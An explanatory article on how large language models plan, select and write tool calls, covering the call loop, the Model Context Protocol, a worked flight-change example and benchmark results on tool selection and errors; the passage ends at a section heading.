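# Tool use by large language models: planning, calling and correcting API calls over several rounds

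## How a language model calls a tool

A large language model (LLM) only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next short piece (a token), so it cannot look up a fare or change a booking by itself. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call or function call. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, detects the request, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from there. Nearly anything that software can do can serve as a tool, such as a database query, a web search, a shell command or a payment. Many tools are application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program gets data from another or has it perform an action.

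Most tasks need more than one call. To move a passenger to another flight, a model has to look up the booking, search for alternatives, compare them with what the passenger asked for and then make the change. Most of these calls depend on what an earlier one returned, and the passenger may also change their mind halfway through. A model that works towards a goal through a series of calls like this is known as an agent.

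### The loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like. The model decides when and how to call these operations but never executes anything itself.

1. The harness sends the model a request that contains the conversation so far and a schema for each tool. A schema is a machine-readable description: the tool's name, its purpose, its parameters with their types, and which of them the model must fill in. According to OpenAI, its service inserts the schemas into the system message (the instructions that precede the conversation) in a syntax that its models have seen in training. For the model, then, a tool is more text to read. The definitions take up room in the model's limited context, and the developer pays for them as input.
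2. The model writes its output. If that output includes a call, the developer receives it as a structured object. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, the object has an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input field with the arguments, which are the values the model has chosen for the parameters.
3. The harness reads the object and runs the matching function. The model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and whatever comes back.
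4. The harness adds the result to the conversation as a new message, labelled with the identifier of the call it answers. It then sends a new request with the original messages, the model's call and the result.
5. The model reads the longer conversation and writes again. If it writes another call, the loop repeats. If it writes only text, the loop ends and the user sees the reply.

The model's only information about the task is what this growing conversation contains. If the harness drops a result or cuts it short, the model can't use the missing part. The same is true of the model's own notes. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate thinking before they answer, and OpenAI requires developers to pass these reasoning items back along with the tool results.

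A model's output may contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write their code as if it always will. The output may also end early because it reached a length limit or the model refused the request. Some calls run on the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches this way, and the model may make several before the developer receives anything. If the model is still searching when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds, the API returns a paused response, which the developer has to send back so the model can continue. When the developer's own harness runs the calls, it can inspect each one first. Anthropic's agent software provides hooks that let a developer block or alter a call before it takes effect.

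### A worked example: changing a flight

A customer of an airline has a seat from Boston to Denver on Friday and wants to fly on Saturday morning instead, for at most $80 more. The airline's assistant has three tools: `get_booking(booking_id)`, `search_flights(origin, destination, date)` and `change_flight(booking_id, flight_id)`. In the format that OpenAI uses, the schema of the last one could look like this:

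```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "change_flight",
  "description": "Move a booking to another flight. Charges any fare difference to the card on file.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Six-character booking code"
      },
      "flight_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "ID of the new flight, as returned by search_flights"
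      }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id", "flight_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The last line turns on a mode in which OpenAI's service makes the model's arguments conform to the schema, but a well-formed code can still belong to the wrong booking. The two descriptions are important because nothing else informs the model that the flight ID must come from an earlier search, or that the call spends the customer's money.

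The customer opens with the request and the booking code, K7Q2MX. The record then continues:

| Step | What the model writes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_booking("K7Q2MX")` | The harness returns: BOS to DEN, Friday 2026-12-11, flight BD418, fare $214 |
| 2 | `search_flights("BOS", "DEN", "2026-12-12")` | The harness returns: BD402 at 07:10, $329; BD412 at 09:35, $268; BD420 at 15:20, $231 |
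| 3 | A text message that offers BD412 for $54 more and asks whether to go ahead | The customer agrees |
| 4 | `change_flight("K7Q2MX", "BD412")` | The harness returns: change confirmed, $54 charged |
| 5 | A text message that confirms the new flight and the charge | The loop ends |

The customer said "Friday", but `search_flights` needs a calendar date, so the model reads the booking and adds a day to its date. Of the three Saturday flights, BD402 costs $115 more and exceeds the budget, and BD420 is cheap but leaves in the afternoon, so only BD412 fits. The model has to make this comparison itself, using figures from two separate tool results.

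A step is one output of the model, whether a call, several calls at once, or a text message. A turn is one message from the user together with every step the model takes before it hands control back to the user, so the record above has five steps in two turns. (Anthropic's agent software instead counts each pass through the loop as a turn, which would make five turns here.) The trajectory is the full record of messages, calls and results in order. The environment is what the calls read or change, here the airline's booking and payment systems. Steps 1 and 2 only read from these systems. Step 4 writes to them and moves money, so the model asks the user first.

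### Planning, invocation and reflection

Whether a trajectory like this one succeeds depends on three abilities. Planning is working out which calls the task needs and in what order. Invocation is writing a call to the right tool with the right arguments. Reflection is using the result of an earlier call, especially a failure, to revise the next call or the whole plan. If BD412 had sold out between steps 2 and 4, `change_flight` would have returned an error, and the model would have had to notice it, search again, and perhaps tell the customer that nothing under $80 was left.

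Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of LLM agents, give this a mathematical form. They treat the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting without full information: the true state (every seat on every flight, say) stays hidden, and the agent sees only observations such as messages and tool results. At time t the agent has a history hₜ, which holds all observations so far along with its own earlier reasoning and actions. It first writes some reasoning zₜ and then takes an action aₜ, which is either a tool call or an answer. The probability of the pair splits in two:

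π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ) = π(zₜ | hₜ) × π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. Planning and reflection belong mostly to the first factor and invocation to the second. A model can choose the correct flight and then copy the wrong ID into the call, or it can carry out a bad plan with a correctly written call. Long tasks are hard because both factors depend on hₜ, which contains everything that went before. If the model misreads the booking date at step 1, every later step starts from the wrong date.

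### The Model Context Protocol

The loop does not specify how a harness finds out which tools exist or how it reaches them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, covers both. Anthropic created it because every new data source had needed its own custom connector, according to the launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. With MCP, the airline can wrap its booking system once, as a server, and any application that supports the protocol can use it.

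Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, which is the application that runs the model, from the clients that the host creates, each of which talks to exactly one server. The full conversation stays with the host. The airline's server receives the calls meant for it and should not be able to read the rest of the chat, or see into other servers. On the wire there are two main exchanges. The client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the schemas; later, when the model has chosen a tool, the client sends `tools/call`. Step 4 of the example would travel roughly like this, leaving out the version and client details that every request must also carry:

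```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_flight",
    "arguments": { "booking_id": "K7Q2MX", "flight_id": "BD412" }
  }
}
```

Before the version of 28 July 2026, a server could keep a session open with a client and remember what had happened in it. Each request now stands alone, and any copy of the server can answer it, as the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explain. A server that has to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier for it. The model must now copy that identifier correctly into each later call, even in a long conversation. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

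A tool may need something from the user in the middle of a call, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. The server then replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers calling, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. Because these are only recommendations, an airline could let `change_flight` run without asking anyone and still comply with the protocol.

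### How a test works

A test of tool use is a collection of tasks, each with an environment, a set of tools and a criterion of success. For the flight task, a tester would fill a mock airline database with one booking and a few Saturday flights, then let the model under test serve a customer. The customer is often a simulated user, a second language model with instructions such as "move to Saturday morning, pay at most $80 extra, give the booking code only when asked". At the end a program can check that the database shows K7Q2MX on flight BD412 and that nothing else has changed, though testers also use other scoring methods. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass. Some tests only compare a single call with a reference answer, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can do a job that takes ten calls. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan,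 Wang et al., 2025) reviews nearly 250 sources and divides the evaluation of tool use into layers: whether an agent can execute single commands, whether it can keep a chain of calls coherent from turn to turn, and whether it invents tools or misreads their output.

### History, 2022 to 2024

The loop took shape in research from late 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, prompted Google's PaLM-540B to alternate between a written thought, an action, and the observation that the action produced. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on a household text game (ALFWorld) and by 10 on a simulated shopping site (WebShop). The gains were mixed on questions that required looking things up in Wikipedia. On the HotpotQA test, it answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for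 reasoning without any tool. It frequently failed by repeating the same thought and action. *ReAct* credited its gains to the interplay of reasoning and acting, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed this. It traced performance on tasks like the household game to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the problem to solve, and found that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, lowered performance. This criticism concerns why the prompts worked. The loop itself remained in use, since later models learned it in training and depend less on examples in a prompt. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had already trained a model of 6.7 billion parameters to use five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. When the model produced a special marker, the software paused generation,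 ran the tool and inserted the result as text, and the model then continued. Toolformer outperformed the far larger GPT-3 at filling in missing facts, but it could not feed one tool's output into another because its training data contained no chained calls.

In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,645 API calls for loading machine-learning models from three large collections, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, also called Gorilla, to write the right call for a plain-language request. Without documentation in the prompt, GPT-4 made up an API in 37% of its answers for one collection, TorchHub, and in 79% for another, TensorFlow Hub; Gorilla did so in 7% and 5%. GPT-4 had to write these calls from memory, whereas the modern loop gives the model the schemas. Two other 2023 projects, API-Bank and ToolLLM, also tested and trained models on API calls. In June of that year,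 according to the documentation of Kanaries, a data-software company, OpenAI added function calling to its service, so that developers could describe functions in a schema and the model would return the arguments as structured data. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, with ready-made servers for products such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

### Tool use in late 2026

Tool calls are now routine in the use of these models. The maintainers of MCP count close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), a report from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, puts MCP calls by ChatGPT users in August 2026 at 98 times their January level, after they more than doubled in the last month. The foundation does not give the January level, and it acknowledges that usage figures cannot show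 where calls fail. The figures do show what people ask for. A one-sentence request for help preparing for a meeting may lead to calls to a calendar, a chat archive, a mailbox and a document store. At Railway, a cloud-hosting company, calls to deploy software and read logs are among the most common. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reports in the MCP release notes that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

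Programming tasks produce some of the longest sequences of tool calls. According to Anthropic, finding out which files are in a folder takes one or two calls, while restructuring a module and updating its tests can take dozens, with the model adjusting after each result. Models also use tools to operate a desktop or a browser. When there are too many tools to load at once, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 onwards can search the catalogue and load only the tools they need.

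Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for common operations such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, and has trained its models on thousands of successful trajectories that use them. The models call these tools more reliably, and recover from errors better, than they do with a custom tool for the same job. But the vast majority of tool traffic goes to custom tools, which developers write for their own systems. The airline's `change_flight` is a custom tool, so a model using it for the first time can rely only on the schema and the conversation.

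## Deciding whether to call a tool, and which one

At each step, the model has to decide whether to call a tool and, if so, which one. When the airline customer asks to move to Saturday, the model has to call a tool because its training data doesn't contain the available seats and fares. If the customer then asks for the time difference between Denver and Boston, the model can answer by itself, and a call would only add cost and delay. Models get both decisions wrong, and their error rates vary widely.

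### When a call helps

Whether a task needs a tool depends on the model as well as on the task. A strong model may multiply two three-digit numbers reliably without a calculator, while a small one needs the help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore measure the value of a call separately for each model and each question. They run a question x once without the tool and once with a compulsory call, and score both answers between 0 and 1. The difference is the utility of the call:

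Δ(x) = s_with(x) − s_without(x)

If calls carry no penalty, the best policy is to call whenever Δ(x) is above zero. If at most K calls are allowed, it is to make up to K calls, choosing those with the largest positive Δ(x). No model can follow either policy exactly, because it has to decide whether to call before it sees the result.

In one of the paper's six tasks, seven models had to describe 500 entities from real chat logs, with web search as the only tool. The table shows five of the models and the percentage of questions on which each one searched.

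| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

The last column picks the better of the two answers in hindsight. Where answers vary from run to run, some of its lead is luck, so it overstates what a good policy could gain. Still, the Mistral model never searched and missed the 13 points it would have gained from search, while the Llama model searched every time. Search improved GPT-5.5's answer on 39% of the questions, but always searching raised its average by only 0.01, so losses on other questions must have nearly cancelled the gains.

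Without search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 350 of the questions poorly or only partly. Search moved 44% of these answers into a higher band of factual accuracy. The model had answered the other 150 questions well, and search moved 32% of those answers into a lower band. When a model already has the right answer, search can't improve it, but irrelevant or wrong material in the results can lead the model away from it.

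### Needless calls and missing calls

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) count both errors in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They put each question to four small open-weight models ten times without tools, and classed it as needing a tool if the model failed even once. Under this strict standard, a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten is still counted as missing a call if it doesn't use the tool. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

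Whether the models called too often or too rarely also varied by model and task. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of the problems and missed a necessary one on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B made a needless call on 15.0% and missed a necessary one on 39.0%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed more calls than it made needlessly, 17.9% against 13.2%. A general instruction to call less often would therefore help Qwen3-8B in arithmetic but hurt it on factual questions.

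Most larger and newer models make few needless calls, at least with clear instructions, but they still skip many necessary ones. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a lookup, in fields such as finance and medicine, and 250 that did not. The mock tools returned values that differ from what a model would probably remember, so answering from memory produced a wrong answer. Seventeen of the models made needless calls on at most 1.6% of the 250 tasks that required no lookup. The other two, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, did so on 78% and 98%. Size does not explain these high rates, since Qwen2.5-72B made no needless calls. Every model skipped some required lookups, from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 15.6%. In the airline's chat, a model would make this mistake if it quoted a baggage fee from its training data when it could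 look up the current fee with one call.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports more needless calls, with an average of 0.93 calls on simple questions across the models it covers. The prompts probably account for part of the difference, because Soni's system prompt specified when to call a tool and when to answer directly. Training may also matter. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers used tools far more often than other open models.

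A model often has the information for a better decision but does not act on it. Researchers can look for this information in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, by training a small classifier called a probe to make predictions from them. Cheng and colleagues found that probes could often predict whether a question was beyond the model, more reliably in arithmetic than for factual questions. By comparing these predictions with what the model did, they traced most of the wrong decisions to the step between the hidden states and the action.

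Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used such a probe in 18 simulated environments. It cut the number of calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Prompts that discouraged needless calls did worse because they suppressed necessary calls too. A probe by Wu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the entity task from 0.72 to 0.76 by making it search more often, but lowered the Mistral model's score on arithmetic word problems with large numbers from 0.51 to 0.43. That probe predicts whether the model needs help. Their probes for predicting whether a tool would provide that help, which depends on what the tool returns, were much less reliable. The method also requires access to hidden states, which outside developers have only for open-weight models.

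### When no offered tool fits

A request may need a tool that isn't on the list. For example, none of the airline's three tools can book a wheelchair. The model should tell the customer this instead of calling `change_flight` or a more destructive tool. *T-Lens* (2026) pairs each request once with tools that can serve it and once with tools that cannot. Most models still called a tool for 6 to 11 of the 203 requests without a suitable one (3% to 5%), while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 68 (a third). These figures cover only the first call a model proposes, so they miss cases where a model initially makes no call but later makes an unsuitable one.

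An unsuitable tool can make a model's answers worse even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy questions in ten fields and put them to six models, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not answer the question. For example, they asked which planet is closest to the Sun and offered a tool that looked up astronomical data. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of the trials and so would score well on a test that only checks whether a model leaves irrelevant tools alone. It could name the anemometer when it had no tools, but when offered a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It apparently assumed that its job was limited to what the tool could do.

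Grok 4.1 Fast and the small GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing, so offering tools doesn't always cause the effect. None of the six models is a current flagship, and newer ones may behave differently. A one-sentence instruction about the scope of the tools brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%, but such an instruction also reduced tool use on some tasks that required it, as Sun and colleagues found with their prompts.

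### How a model matches a request to a tool

When a model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name like any other text, with no separate lookup step. Training has made the names that fit the request more probable. The model can judge that fit only from the tools' schemas, mainly their names and descriptions, so it can choose the wrong tool when two have similar schemas.

Suppose the airline adds a fourth tool, `rebook_flight`, which moves passengers free of charge after the airline cancels their flight. If its description is just "Rebook a passenger on another flight", it fits the customer's request for Saturday just as well as `change_flight` does. A model that picks `rebook_flight` writes a valid call and gets a confirmation, and the airline loses $54. Adding "Use only if the airline cancelled the original flight" to the description would give the model a reason to choose `change_flight`.

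According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The article gives `query_db_orders`, with the description "Execute order query", as an example of a bad definition. Its improved version is `search_customer_orders`, with a description that lists the search criteria (date range, status, total amount) and what the tool returns.

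Distractors are tools that the model sees but does not need for the task. Those from an unrelated field are usually easy to ignore. The difficult ones do something close to what the task requires. Real catalogues contain many of these because software products tend to offer several operations on the same data.

### MCP-Atlas

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models select tools, using 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, including search engines, databases, Slack, GitHub and financial data services. People wrote the tasks in everyday language without naming any tools or servers. A typical task takes 3 to 6 calls. Most tasks involve at least two servers, and in about a third the choice of a later call depends on an earlier result. For each task the model sees 10 to 25 tools, including the 3 to 7 it needs and 5 to 10 distractors, which usually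 come from the same servers. For instance, a model that needs the distance between two places may see both Google Maps' distance tool and its tool for converting addresses to coordinates.

The score depends only on the final answer. The developers broke each correct answer into factual claims. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives each claim 1 point, half a point or none. A task counts as passed if the average reaches 0.75. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 78% of the time.

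On a benchmark run by the data company Scale AI, the best model in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.1% and GPT-5 passed 44.5%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed 7.2%. Scale AI reports that Llama 4 Maverick passed 0.8%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also sorted the failed tasks by their main cause. Averaged over 13 models, 56.7% of the failures lay in tool usage, 30.3% in understanding the task, 8.5% in the final answer and 4.5% in reasoning. A finer breakdown gives these shares:

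| What went wrong | Share of failed tasks |
|---|---|
| The model called no tool | 36.0% |
| It stopped after completing part of the task | 25.8% |
| It wrote wrong arguments | 14.2% |
| Its final answer was wrong despite correct calls | 8.5% |
| It left out some of the calls | 6.5% |
| Other causes | 9.0% |

In more than a third of the failures, the model thus simply did not make a call it needed, on tasks that nobody could solve from memory. These averages count each model equally, including several that failed nine tasks in ten. Tool usage accounted for a smaller share of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, 47.5%, and misunderstood or unfinished tasks accounted for 36.0%.

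The table has no row for choosing the wrong tool, although Bandi and colleagues describe this as the most common failure in tool usage. In their example, a user asked for the abstract of a paper on advertising and for the dates of the company's most successful campaign. The model found the paper, then searched a memory server for the campaign, found only data about a construction company, and told the user that the information was not available. It was in Notion, a note-taking service whose tools the model had access to but never called. This could count as a wrong choice of tool, a missing call or a task abandoned halfway, which suggests why such failures are hard to separate. The human raters also agreed with Gemini's classification of failures 78% of the time, so the shares may not be exact.

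Results also varied with the kind of tool. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 71.5% of the tasks on databases and similar tools but 55.8% of those on coding tools. Averaged over the models, 71% of the failures on coding tools were in tool usage.

Scores have since risen, partly because the test changed. In April 2026 Scale AI improved the judge, began retrying calls that failed for temporary reasons, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a budget of 100 calls. Under the new rules Claude Opus 4.5 scores 69.8%, 7.5 points more than before. By October 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The error margins of about two points overlap, so the order of these three is uncertain. Under the new rules, the best score has risen about 18 points since Claude Opus 4.5.

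A laboratory's own figures can differ from these. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, published before the April change, gives 67.2% for GPT-5.4 and 60.6% for GPT-5.2, whereas Scale AI now lists them at 70.6% and 67.6%. All these scores are for tasks that have a single user message and only read data. The scoring doesn't penalize wasted calls, so a model can try several wrong tools and still pass.

### Large catalogues: sending every schema

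MCP-Atlas shows a model at most 25 tools, but a company may have thousands. The simplest way to offer them is to put all their schemas in the prompt, so that no tool is missed by a search step. This is the sensible choice for a handful of tools, or for tools that nearly every conversation uses.

Tool schemas use more tokens as the catalogue grows and the task gets longer, because the harness sends them again with every request. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives the total as K × (τ₁ + … + τ_N) tokens for K requests and N tools, where τᵢ is the length of one definition, typically 200 to 500 tokens. With 120 tools of 395 tokens each and 30 requests, the total is 1.42 million tokens. At OpenAI's launch price for GPT-5.4, $2.50 per million input tokens, the schemas alone would cost about $3.55. Providers store the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge less when it recurs. Here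 the reduced rate is a tenth of the normal price, which brings the bill below 50 cents.

This discount does not make the prompt any shorter. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that at PayPal, all the schemas together take 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user writes anything. Much smaller collections can also take up a lot of space. Anthropic counts about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools from five servers, of which Slack's 11 tools account for 21,000.

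The harness determines how many tool schemas the model receives. In a comparison on one programming task, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that Codex, Claude Code and two other programming harnesses sent all 44 schemas of GitHub's MCP server with every request. Another harness, Hermes, sent a sixth as many and was the only one that could use the server cheaply. Because only Hermes sent fewer schemas, the comparison can't show for certain that this was why it was cheaper.

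### Retrieval by similarity

A harness can instead pick out a few likely tools before the language model sees anything. The traditional method, BM25, scores each tool's description by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. Embedding retrieval also finds descriptions that express a similar meaning in different words. A separate model, the encoder, turns the request and every description into vectors (lists of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The harness then passes on the tools whose vectors are closest to the request's. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a retrieval layer of this kind for MCP servers.

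Shortlisting tools by their similarity to the request keeps the prompt short however large the catalogue grows, and the ranking needs no extra step from the main model. But similarity is a poor guide to which tools a task needs. A customer who asks to move to Saturday doesn't mention looking up a booking, so `get_booking` may rank low even though the task can't start without it. When a request has several parts, the words in one part also interfere with the search for tools the others need. If the right tool isn't shortlisted, the model can't choose it and may have no sign that it exists.

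### A search tool for the model

The model can also search for tools itself. In late 2025 Anthropic introduced a search tool that takes up about 500 tokens. The developer marks the other tools as deferred, which keeps them out of the context until the model writes a query. The service then adds the full schemas of the matching tools, usually three to five, to the conversation. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The company recommends keeping the three to five most used tools loaded at all times. OpenAI's version, which came with GPT-5.4, also gives the model a short list of what is available, so it can base its queries on that list.

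Searching for tools adds a step, but the model can try other words if a search fails, and it can search again if it needs another tool later in the task. On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose with tool search from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI ran 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers connected, once with every schema in the prompt and once with tool search. Tool search reduced total tokens by 47%, and accuracy stayed the same.

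The gain in accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 9 to zero as the models get newer. Newer models may be better at ignoring distractors. If so, the main reason to use search now is to reduce cost and save room in the context window. However, the two companies used different tasks, and a catalogue of 220 tools is still small compared with PayPal's.

### A small model as selector

A much smaller and cheaper model can learn to search for tools well. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), Zhou, Magesh and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters solely to select tools. The selector first splits the request into substeps, such as "book a flight" and "find a hotel". BM25 then retrieves up to 15 candidate tools for each substep, and the selector reads their descriptions and picks one.

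The training began with examples written by a larger model, Llama-4-Maverick, and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the selector tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. For the picking stage the reward is 1 for the right tool and 0 otherwise. The reward for splitting combines two quantities. If a request requires N tools and the selector writes n substeps, of which m lead BM25 to a required tool that no earlier substep has matched, then

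precision = m / n  recall = (1/N) × (1/ρ₁ + … + 1/ρₘ)

where ρ is the rank of the matched tool in the list of candidates. The reward is their harmonic mean. Suppose a request requires two tools and the selector writes three substeps, one of which finds nothing, while the others find the right tools at ranks 1 and 2. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, and the reward is about 0.71. Superfluous substeps lower the first quantity, and vague wording lowers the second because the right tool slips down the list.

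The three models chose exactly the right set of tools for 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of 2,124 test requests, drawing on a catalogue of 1,419 APIs. Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters and received no special training, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods. Most of the 8B model's improvement came from imitating the examples, which raised its score from 20.5% to 36.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 41.5%. Lengthening the list of candidate tools improved the success rate up to 20 tools, but extending it to 30 did not raise it further, because a longer list is more likely to contain the right tool but also adds distractors.

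The selector also worked on catalogues it had not trained on. With 11,474 mostly new tools, the 8B model scored 25.8%, against 20.8% for Llama-4-Maverick, and on the Gorilla project's APIs it scored 29.9% against 16.0%. It scored lower on TaskBench, 72.8% against 80.6%, where requests need several tools from unfamiliar fields. Zhou and colleagues conclude that splitting up a request takes some knowledge of the field.

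These results are good evidence for training a selector, but weaker evidence for using this one as it stands. Llama-4-Maverick dates from April 2025 and is far from the strongest model available to prompt today, and even the best selector gets most requests wrong under this strict measure. The design also assumes that no substep needs another's output. It can choose a set of tools before the work starts, but it can't revise that set when a result changes what the task requires. *ToolSearcher* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search repeatedly, and part of the training teaches it to distinguish tools with similar functions.

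### When only the documentation mentions a tool

Many companies have no complete catalogue of operations, and employees find out which one to use by reading internal documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) simulates this for a bank's customer service. The model starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only as function signatures in a set of 698 documents about products, rules and procedures, and the model can call one only after finding its name there. In one of the 97 tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a bank card, but given the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions, the model has to cancel it instead. A task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and counts as solved if the bank's database ends up in the right state.

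GPT-5.2, with a high reasoning setting and a command line for searching the documents as files, solved the most tasks, at 25.5%. No setup solved more than 13.4% of the tasks in all four attempts. On average, the models solved 19.2% of tasks with the command line and about 17% with either embedding retrieval or BM25, but the command line took more searches and made the customer wait longer. Only the recent models with a high reasoning setting benefited from it. How a model words its queries matters as much as the search engine. With the same embedding retrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the necessary documents, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%.

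Shi and colleagues also put all the documents, about 195,000 tokens, in the prompt. The best models then solved only about 12% of the tasks, fewer than with search. OpenAI found no such loss with the schemas of 36 servers. But schemas are short and separate, while the bank's documents refer to one another and many describe nearly identical products.

Finding the right tool is only part of the difficulty here. When the models received exactly the documents that each task required, the best score rose to just 39.7%, for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 gained only 7 points over its best search method. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from applying the documents. In about 23% of the failures, the models searched inefficiently or made an assumption when they should have checked or asked the customer. One customer wanted to know which account paid the highest referral bonus, and many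 models looked only at credit cards. Another 14.5% of the failures involved products whose terms depend on each other. In one case, a model recommended a savings account because it earned a bonus with a certain credit card, although a different account paid more interest on its own.

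## Writing the call correctly

Once the model has chosen a tool, it must write a call that the harness can read and the tool can carry out. The call must be valid JSON, the text format that most model services use for structured data. It must name a function that exists, include every required parameter and no unknown ones, and give each value the right type. The values must also be correct for this customer.

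In the flight example, the model should write the first call in the table below, and each of the other calls contains one error. The date error appears in a call to `search_flights` because `change_flight` takes no date.

| Call | Error | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `change_flight` `{"booking_id": "K7Q2MX", "flight_id": "BD412"}` | None | |
| `change_flight` `{"booking_id": "K7Q2MX", "flight_id": "BD412"` | Malformed JSON: no closing brace | The JSON parser |
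| `change_flight` `{"booking_id": "K7Q2MX", "flight_id": "BD412", "seat": "window"}` | Invented parameter | The schema check, because the schema forbids additional properties |
| `change_flight` `{"booking_id": "K7Q2MX", "flight_id": ["BD412"]}` | Wrong type: a list instead of a string | The schema check |
| `search_flights` `{"origin": "BOS", "destination": "DEN", "date": "12/12/2026"}` | Wrong date format | The schema check if the schema specifies a format, otherwise at best the airline's software |
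| `change_flight` `{"booking_id": "K7Q2MX", "flight_id": "BD420"}` | Valid call, wrong flight | No schema check |

If the schema only requires the date to be a string, "12/12/2026" passes validation, but the airline's software may reject it or assume an order for the day and month. Either order gives 12 December here, but "05/12/2026" could mean 5 December or 12 May.

The last call is the most dangerous because BD420 exists and has a free seat, so the airline's system confirms the change and the customer ends up on an afternoon flight. Only comparing the call with the customer's request can reveal the mistake.

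### Which errors models make

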